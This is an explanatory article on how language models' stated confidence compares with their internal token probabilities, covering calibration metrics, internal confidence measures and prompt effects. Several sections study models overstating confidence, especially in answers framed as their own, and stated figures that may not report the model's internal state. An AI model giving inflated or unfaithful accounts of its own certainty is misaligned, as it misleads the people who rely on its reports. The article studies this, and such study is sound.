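# Agreement between internal probabilities and stated confidence in language models

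## What a model computes and what it says

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. These probabilities are one sign of how certain the model is. Another is the model's reply when a user asks how sure it is, such as "95% sure", "fairly confident" or "guessing". Since at least 2022, researchers have compared these two signs with each other and with whether the model's answers are correct, because people who rely on the answers usually see only the stated confidence.

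### From raw scores to a sampled answer

The last step of the network's computation gives each token a raw score, its logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For a token i with score L(i),

P(i) = e^L(i) / Σ e^L(j),

where the sum runs over every token j. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that only two tokens have scores worth counting: "Canberra" with 5.0 and "Sydney" with 4.6. The two powers of e come to about 148.4 and 99.5, so "Canberra" gets 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.40. These are token probabilities. Only the gap between scores counts, so scores of 1.0 and 0.6 would give the same result.

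The program that runs the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Over a hundred runs, it would write "Canberra" about sixty times and "Sydney" about forty. Developers can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides every score before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the two scores and raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.69, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers it to 0.55. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

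Most answers contain more than one token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72, and a long answer can have a tiny probability even if every token was nearly certain. Researchers therefore often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives about 0.85 for the two-token example (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

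Token probabilities also depend on wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that these probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, while a person who voices doubt is doubting the claim itself. For example, the probability of a single belief may be split among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". The effect is small for a one-word answer, but for a paragraph it can outweigh everything else that affects the probability. This is one reason researchers have built other measures of internal confidence from repeated samples and from the network's activations.

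### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which directly rewards accurate probabilities. If a model gave 0.9 to continuations that appeared only 70% of the time, a simple correction would lower its training error, so a model near the minimum of that error should have few such faults. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) builds on this link between training and calibration, and presents evidence that the distribution of a base model's sampled answers, grouped by meaning, is also well calibrated.

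A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions, so companies do not usually offer one to the public. They train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Users talk to it through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which words came from the user and which from the assistant.

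Tuning a base model improves its answers but makes its probabilities less accurate. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured the gap between the probabilities the models assigned to the options and the actual frequency of correct answers. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and widened the gap by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points to the gap. The increase varied widely between models, at about 2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 32 in the smallest Gemma.

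Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested finished models, so it is less clear which part of the further training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages one at a time and attributed the harm to instruction tuning; applying RLHF to an instruction-tuned model made calibration no worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) includes a quick experiment with an RLHF model that at first looked very miscalibrated, because reinforcement learning had concentrated its predictions on whatever earned the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 on every task largely corrected this. At that temperature, a probability of 0.90 on one of two answers falls to about 0.71. This suggests that the model's scores still contained usable information about certainty and that training had mostly exaggerated the gaps between them. The researchers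 added that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct, and companies have since trained models far more heavily.

### Asking the model

Suppose the user then asks, "How sure are you?" The question and the earlier answer become part of the text the model has to continue. Softmax assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, including "95" and "60", and the program samples one. The token "95" might have a probability of 0.3, which is how likely it is to come next in the conversation. That 0.3 has no fixed relation to the 0.6 that "Canberra" had when the model gave its answer. The 0.6 appears nowhere in the visible text, and although the network may carry some trace of it in its activations, nothing in the procedure requires the stated confidence to match it.

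Developers can train a model to state confidence that reflects its accuracy. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on arithmetic. They measured how often GPT-3 answered each type of problem correctly, then trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples to state that percentage after its answers. On new problems with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0, against 37.4 for the token probabilities (on a scale where 100 is the worst possible score). On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, with an error of 10.4 against 15.5. The training aimed to match stated confidence to GPT-3's success rate, so any agreement with its token probabilities would have been a by-product.

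*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which a model's internal probability and stated confidence disagree. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and measured internal confidence as the chosen option's share of the total probability for all options. They then asked the models to rate their certainty on a six-step scale, which they converted to numbers from 0 to 1. Asked "Where would you be concerned about finding a cavity?", a model answered "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69 but rated itself "very certain", or 1.00. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", the model chose "School" with an internal confidence of 0.99 but a stated confidence of only 0.20. The low rating is arguably more sensible, since the token probability reflects only which listed option fits best, and a model could not know the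 answer. Such mismatches are common enough that *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between the two measures across 30 open models.

### Agreement, calibration and honesty

In the example of Australia's capital, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, answers "Canberra", and says it is 95% sure. Canberra is correct, but one correct answer cannot show whether 60% or 95% was the right level of confidence. To find out, an investigator has to collect many questions on which the model gives the same two figures and count how many it answers correctly.

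| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Which figure is calibrated? | Do the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95% | 60 | the internal one | no |
| 0.60 | 95% | 95 | the stated one | no |
| 0.60 | 95% | 80 | neither | no |
| 0.60 | 60% | 40 | neither | yes |

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Agreement compares the model's internal probability with its stated confidence, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The first two rows both show a disagreement of 35 points, although the stated confidence is badly misleading in the first row and a good guide in the second. The last row shows perfect agreement, but the stated confidence is 20 points too high.

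Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any internal state. They observed that a calibrated model can fail this test, because it could imitate a calibrated person without holding the same beliefs. In the second row of the table, the model might write "95%" because people writing about capital cities tend to sound sure. The figure would be accurate, but it would not report the model's internal state. They thought this unlikely for a model that stays calibrated over many different kinds of question. Their own training labels weaken that argument a little, because a model could match them by recognising the type of problem, without using any internal state about the particular answer.

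A gap between a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence does not prove dishonesty, because the stated figure may track some other internal state. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that this state could be the model's readiness to commit to its answer. In four models that answer without a written reasoning stage, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The pattern also held in four reasoning models. A model of this kind that states 95% confidence may be accurately reporting its readiness to commit, while a reader takes the figure as the chance that the answer is correct.

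### Three measures

Correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. If a model's stated confidence is always 20 points higher than its internal confidence, the correlation between them is 1 even though the two never match, so a study of agreement also has to report the distance between them.

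Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures miscalibration. The investigator sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten points each, takes the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

where |B| is the number of answers in a bin and N the number in all. In the first row of the table the stated figure has an ECE of 0.35 and the internal one an ECE of 0. The measure has a known loophole. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Such a figure is calibrated and useless for telling a good answer from a bad one.

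AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding ten points to every confidence leaves it unchanged. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer scores 0.5, however often it is right.

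Stated confidence can have a lower calibration error than agreement among sampled answers and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Resolution measures how far the accuracy within each confidence bin departs from the overall accuracy. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence, once calibrated, clustered near that rate. These were small Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is an open question.

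### Who has only the stated figure

Chatbot users and automated agents that act on another model's output see only text. Developers who build on commercial models could once request token probabilities along with the answer, but several of the main ways to do this are no longer available. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so developers cannot get token probabilities from those two models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns that field empty. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who lost access to token probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to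 gpt-5-mini asked whether anyone had another way to score confidence.

Without access to a model's token probabilities, users still have two inexpensive ways to gauge its confidence: they can ask the same question many times, or ask the model how sure it is. Companies publish little that helps readers judge whether stated confidence is reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey. Because access is restricted, researchers who want to compare stated confidence with token probabilities have to work largely with open models, most of them smaller than the ones the public uses.

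Judging whether a model's stated confidence is an honest report of its internal confidence requires several tests taken together. An investigator first has to choose an internal measure that suits the task and a way of asking that does not itself produce the answer. The two figures can then be compared question by question, and the same comparison works for ordinary answers in which the only sign of doubt is a "probably" or an "I think". Scoring the answers shows whether stated confidence separates the right ones from the wrong ones. A harder test is whether the model's reports about its own certainty contain information that an outsider could not guess from the same text. Researchers with access to the network can also look for the activations that produce the number and alter them to see if it changes. Repeating the question or objecting to the answer shows how stable the figure is, and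 experiments with human readers measure how much confidence they take from the wording.

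## Choosing the internal measure of confidence

To test whether a model's stated 95% confidence in the answer "Canberra" agrees with its internal confidence, an investigator first has to choose how to measure the internal confidence. Token probabilities, repeated answers and activations can give very different values for the same answer.

### Probabilities of options and answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The model sees the question with lettered options, and the investigator reads the probability of each letter at the point where the answer begins. These probabilities add up to less than 1 because some probability always goes to other tokens, such as "The". To correct for this, Kumar and colleagues first find every token that could stand for each option, such as "A" and "a", and keep only the highest probability among them. They then divide the chosen option's probability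 by the total for all the options. If "A" (Canberra) has a probability of 0.48, "a" 0.02, "B" (Sydney) 0.24 and "C" (Melbourne) 0.08, they drop "a", the other three add up to 0.80, and the internal confidence in Canberra is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60.

Each option is a single token, so the probability of one belief cannot split among several phrasings. However, the figure only compares the listed answers with each other, so their shares add up to 1 even if all of them are wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this weakness by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration dropped sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely.

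For an open question, the investigator can use the probability of the whole answer, with or without the correction for length. The correction can hide a single doubtful token. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.30, the product is 0.27 but the corrected figure is 0.88. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the lowest token probability instead, here 0.30, on the grounds that one wrong digit ruins a numerical answer. None of these formulas solves the phrasing problem, and *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as answers get longer. It proposes asking questions about each claim in a long answer and scoring the short replies.

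The internal probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the length-corrected probability of each answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The ranking of answers also changed, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is a neutral baseline, and they recommend measuring the probability in the context where it will be used, which for a model's own answers is the prompt that produced them.

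### P(True)

Another way around the phrasing problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced this measure, called P(True). The model answers the question. The investigator then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of "(A)". This probability applies to the claim, so it isn't split among the different ways to phrase it.

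With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples mostly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then much more likely to be correct than answers in general. The models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models, possibly because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

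P(True) is an awkward measure for testing agreement because investigators obtain it by asking the model to assess itself. P(True) and a stated percentage are therefore responses to nearly the same question. They could match closely while both differ from the probability the model gave "Canberra" when it answered.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

An investigator who can see only text can ask the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define a model's confidence in a claim A from k sampled answers as

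conf(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k.

The researchers took 20 samples per question and used another model, Google's Gemini Ultra, to judge which ones contradicted the claim. On 100 examples, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

Suppose ten samples give Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The sampling agreement is 0.6 if the user received the answer "Canberra", because four samples contradict it, and 0.3 if the user received "Sydney". A vague sample such as "a city in the south-east" contradicts neither answer, so it would count in favour of both. With ten samples the standard error is about 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 takes a hundred. At a sampling temperature near zero, agreement is close to 1 however evenly the model's probabilities were split.

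Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it as a three-step method: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the method uses a model that judges whether each answer implies the other. In the original version, p(c) is the sum of the token probabilities of the answers in a group. A simpler version, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the samples and so needs only text. In the Canberra example,

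H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten samples had the same meaning the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be 2.30.

Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the user received "Canberra" or "Sydney", whereas agreement depends on which answer the user received. Entropy also depends on how the other samples are distributed, which doesn't affect agreement. Six samples of Canberra and four of Sydney give an agreement of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67. If the other four samples name four different cities, agreement is still 0.6 but entropy rises to 1.23. Since entropy isn't a probability, an investigator can't subtract it from a stated 95%. Zhang and colleagues reversed its sign and measured only its correlation with stated confidence.

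Zhang and colleagues' version of the formula averages −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that such an average is correct only if the groups are themselves drawn according to their probabilities. With the shares in the Canberra example, the unweighted average is 1.34, but the correct entropy is 0.90. The error is larger when the model is nearly certain. For nine samples of Canberra and one of Sydney, the unweighted average is 1.20 and the correct entropy is 0.33.

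Grouping can also go wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which the implication test separates two correct answers, such as two descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". If this test split the six Canberra answers into groups of four and two, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28 even though the model's beliefs had not changed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings with a human rater's. Two versions of the implication test and a method based on text similarity scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of match, where 1 is perfect.

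Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats consistently. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may answer "Sydney" in ten samples out of ten, giving an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. If the model then stated 95% confidence, that figure would closely match the internal measure but be poorly calibrated.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that estimates a quantity from another model's activations. To build one, an investigator runs the language model on many questions with known answers and records the activations at the token just after the model's answer. The investigator then fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict whether the answer was correct, and tests it on questions not used for fitting. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1.

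What a probe's output means depends on the label the probe was trained to predict. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes two probes trained on the same activations of Gemma 4, an open Google model. One predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66, and the other predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Either output could be called "internal confidence". A probe may also pick up information that the model does not use when it answers or states its confidence.

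Trained readouts may not carry over to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to their model and retrained the whole model so that this output would predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the output separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Training on more kinds of task raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

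| Measure | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Token probabilities for the options | None |
| Whole-answer probability | Probabilities of all the answer's tokens | None, if read as the model answers |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra run |
| Sampling agreement | Text only | Often 10 to 20 more answers, plus a judge model |
| Semantic entropy | Text only for the discrete version | 5 to 10 or more answers, plus a grouping model |
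| Probe | Activations | Many questions with known answers to train it, then almost nothing |

Providers of many commercial models restrict access to token probabilities, so only the two sampling measures can be used with those models. These measures also require the most computation per answer.

### Temperature scaling

Instruction tuning often pushes option probabilities close to 1. Zhang and colleagues found this crowding in many of the tuned models they tested, and it makes agreement hard to measure, because an internal figure that barely varies can't rise and fall with anything. Temperature scaling spreads the values out again by applying a temperature T above 1 to the options after the model has answered:

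confidence = softmax(ℓ / T) for the chosen option,

where ℓ is the list of the options' log-probabilities. With two options and a T of 2.5, a probability of 0.9999 becomes 0.98 and a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, so a difference of one point grows to about eleven.

Choosing T requires a separate set of questions with known answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* used the T that minimised expected calibration error on 1,000 questions for one benchmark and 500 for another, then applied it to new questions. A fitted T may not carry over to a different prompt. Kim and Kang found that a calibration adjustment fitted in one context did not work in another.

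Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so scaling never changes which option ranks first. With only two options, it also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, that order can change. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on one question and 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 on another. The first question has the higher confidence, but at a T of 2 its top probability falls to 0.43, while the second question's falls only to 0.55. The order reverses because the first question has three rival options for the probability to spread to and the second has only one.

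Scaling also changes what a test of agreement compares. It fits the model's probabilities to the correct answers, so the scaled probability partly measures accuracy. A stated confidence of 85% may match the scaled probability because both are calibrated, even though the model's raw probability was 0.99. Reporting agreement with both the raw and the scaled probability is therefore useful.

### Models that reason before answering

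Reasoning models write a long derivation before the final answer, and by the time they reach the answer it usually follows from what they have just written. Suppose a model's derivations lead to Canberra 60% of the time and to Sydney 40% of the time, and each ends with its city at a probability of 0.999. The final token suggests near certainty in every run, but the uncertainty lies in which derivation the model happened to write. The probability of an answer is

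P(answer) = Σ P(derivation) × P(answer | derivation),

summed over all possible derivations. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) notes that the number of derivations grows exponentially with their length, so no one can compute the sum exactly. Sampling whole derivations and counting the final answers estimates it, and would give about 0.6 here, but ten samples then cost ten full derivations.

Researchers have looked for methods that take less compute, such as interrupting the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* cut each derivation off at 95% of its length, told the model to give its current answer, and read the option probabilities there. The right moment to read them depended on the task. On one set of hard exam questions, the probabilities at the 95% mark barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Reading them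 after the full derivation raised it only to 0.58.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole derivation does not work well either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, tested eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems and found an average calibration error of 39.3% for the length-corrected probability and 42.4% for the mean token probability. They had noticed that an earlier method, which multiplies the probabilities of the tokens most relevant to the answer, generally became better calibrated when they replaced all those probabilities with a single constant. The useful signal seemed to be the number of tokens, so they looked for a better set of tokens to count.

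Li and colleagues have a second model read the same derivation, and count the places where the two models' predictions for the next token differ sharply. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such place, to a minimum of 0.05 at ten or more. This cut the average error to 13.0%, but the researchers had to set the threshold for a sharp difference separately for each family of models, and they tested the method only on mathematics. It is also a doubtful measure of internal confidence, because it depends on a second model. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, they compare two outside models instead, so the measure uses no internal information from the model that wrote the answer.

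Other work measures confidence from how the derivation unfolds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) follows three measures of uncertainty along the text and reports that their pattern strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct on mathematical and logical problems. *U-Space* (2026) cites evidence that the length of the derivation alone is a competitive signal of confidence in models trained to reason. Both may help predict errors, but length in particular is not a probability that can be compared with a stated 95%. No method has yet become the standard replacement for the final token's probability.

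### No single internal confidence

Measured agreement depends on which internal measure is used. In the reasoning example, a stated confidence of 60% would match the sampling agreement exactly but differ from the final token's probability by 40 points. Even with the same formula, the choice of context can change the result. When Kim and Kang computed token confidence using the prompt that had produced the answer instead of the bare question, the difference in calibration error between stated and token confidence shifted by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this changed which of the two was better calibrated.

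The internal measure should refer to the same thing as the stated confidence, whether or not it amounts to what the model believes. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a question, before the model has written anything, from uncertainty about an answer given the derivation that led to it. If a model states its confidence before answering, a natural comparison is how often its most common answer appears across samples. If it states 95% after a derivation it can still read, that is not necessarily a mistake even when sampling agreement is 0.6, because the derivation may justify the higher figure. For a multiple-choice question without a derivation, the option probability in the original prompt is the closest match and takes very little compute. Investigators should choose the measure before seeing the results, because with so many available, one is likely to agree with the stated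 confidence by chance.

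## Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence also depends on how the investigator asks for it. For an answer such as "Canberra", the investigator chooses what kind of reply to request, when to request it and how to refer to the answer. These choices can shift the stated confidence by tens of points while the answer stays the same.

### From training to prompting

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that a prompt could be enough for instruction-tuned models, without such training. Their prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. They reported that these stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Researchers still use the prompt, including Kim and Kang, who used it to obtain their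 stated figures.

Miao Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). Stated confidence tended to be too high, and agreement among sampled answers worked better. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, one proposed explanation for the overconfidence is that models imitate the way people express certainty. Xiong's results are compatible with those of Tian's group, which compared stated confidence with token probabilities rather than with sampling. By 2026, researchers were testing parts of the request that earlier work had mostly left fixed, including the confidence scale.

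### A number or a named level

When a model states its confidence as a named level, the level must be converted to a number before it can be compared with an internal probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven levels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 0.67, but a model may not use the phrase that way. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a range for each of ten levels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Investigators should fix the values in advance. Ghosh and colleagues rejected setting each level's value to the accuracy of the answers given that level, because this was circular and would make any set of labels look calibrated.

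Evidence is mixed on whether models give the same information when they state confidence in numbers and in words. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared ratings from 1 to 10 with ten matching phrases and found strong agreement in models' assessments of their own competence. Ghosh and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.13 between a number from 0 to 100 and five named levels. They also tried a third format, in which the model could answer, scoring +1 if right and −2 if wrong, or pass and score 0. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

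These were small models, and most of the numbers they gave were so close to 100 that there was little variation to correlate. Larger models appear steadier, at least under minor rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a number from 0 to 1 on 100 questions, using two wordings of the request, and the replies to the two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, neither named levels nor numbers had a clear advantage at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 for ten named levels and 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers.

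### The scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100 is a good choice. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating, and explained that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top absolute certainty. Only the numbers at the two ends changed from one scale to another. They also included a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, in the comparison of fine and coarse scales.

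The main measure was the M-ratio, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means the stated confidence captures all the information available, and 0 means it captures none.

| Scale | M-ratio, average of seven models | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
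| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

All seven models did best on the scale from 0 to 20. The advantage over the scale from 0 to 100 was between 0.03 and 0.08. In the models that Dai and Wang retested, it remained when they raised the sampling temperature, gave the model a different role or reversed the ends of the scale. Accuracy varied by less than one point across scales, so the difference came from the confidence figures, not the answers.

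Raising the bottom of the scale, so that it ran from 60 to 100, lowered GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43, because the models kept giving figures near the top instead of using the whole range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies fell clearly outside it. Even changing the top from 100 to 97 lowered the M-ratio slightly in every model.

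The advantage of the 0–20 scale is probably smaller than it looks in the table. To calculate the M-ratio, Dai and Wang counted a figure as high confidence if it was above 90% of the scale, or 95% in a second version. Only a 10 passes the 90% mark on a 0–10 scale, while 19 and 20 both pass it on a 0–20 scale, so some of the difference may come from the cut-off. Calibration error also improved on the 0–20 scale, but the size of the improvement depended on the bins. GPT-5.2's error on the knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. GPT-5.2 also solved only 78% of the grade-school mathematics problems, which is puzzlingly low for a model of its generation. The 0–20 scale is a reasonable choice that takes no extra work, but the evidence for it comes from one experiment with these weaknesses.

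### In the same reply or afterwards

An investigator can ask for the answer and the model's confidence in one call, or ask for the confidence in a second call, which allows the question about confidence to vary while the answer stays fixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 99 trivia questions. For DeepSeek Flash, the AUROC was 0.956 when the model gave its confidence with the answer and 0.920 when it did so in a second call. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding values were 0.937 and 0.959. Each model made only eight or nine mistakes, so chance could explain both differences. The level of confidence can also change. In the second call, DeepSeek's average confidence was 0.78, although 91% of its answers were right.

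Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for asking a model to rate its confidence separately from solving the problem. They compared a prompt that asked a model only to rate its chance of answering correctly with one that asked it to solve the problem and rate itself. For each prompt, they found one direction in the model's activations that separated high stated confidence from low, and another that separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. They then measured the alignment of the two directions on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the alignment reached +0.26 when the model only rated itself and −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

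Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the result shows an effect of the instructions. The rating-only prompt also measures something different, because the model rates its chance of answering a question correctly before it has given an answer.

It is less clear whether a model should reason about its certainty before giving a figure. Reasoning gives it a chance to notice a mistake, but the figure then depends on text that did not exist when the model answered. Dai and Wang left out this reasoning so that it would not interfere with their test of scales, and the ten-level prompt described above forbids it. Researchers who allow it should also measure the internal probability after the reasoning.

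### "Your answer" or "the answer"

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in answers presented as their own. They took four-option questions from MMLU and asked six open models to rate every option in turn. In one version, the option appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had chosen it, and the next message asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the option, and asked about "the answer". The researchers measured confidence as a percentage, as one of seven named levels and as P(True).

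Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence figures should add up to 100%. Depending on the format, the totals averaged about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Both versions were overconfident, and attributing the answers to the model made this worse.

The increase was smallest for P(True), at 16 points on average, and largest for named levels, at 27. It also varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 35 in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5.2 also had a larger increase for named levels (22 points) than for percentages (11 points). Beyond multiple choice, the six open models also showed the increase on mathematics problems and on questions with no listed options.

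This makes it less likely that the models were agreeing with the user, because agreement would have raised confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, including "your" versus "the", so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the answer's position alone.

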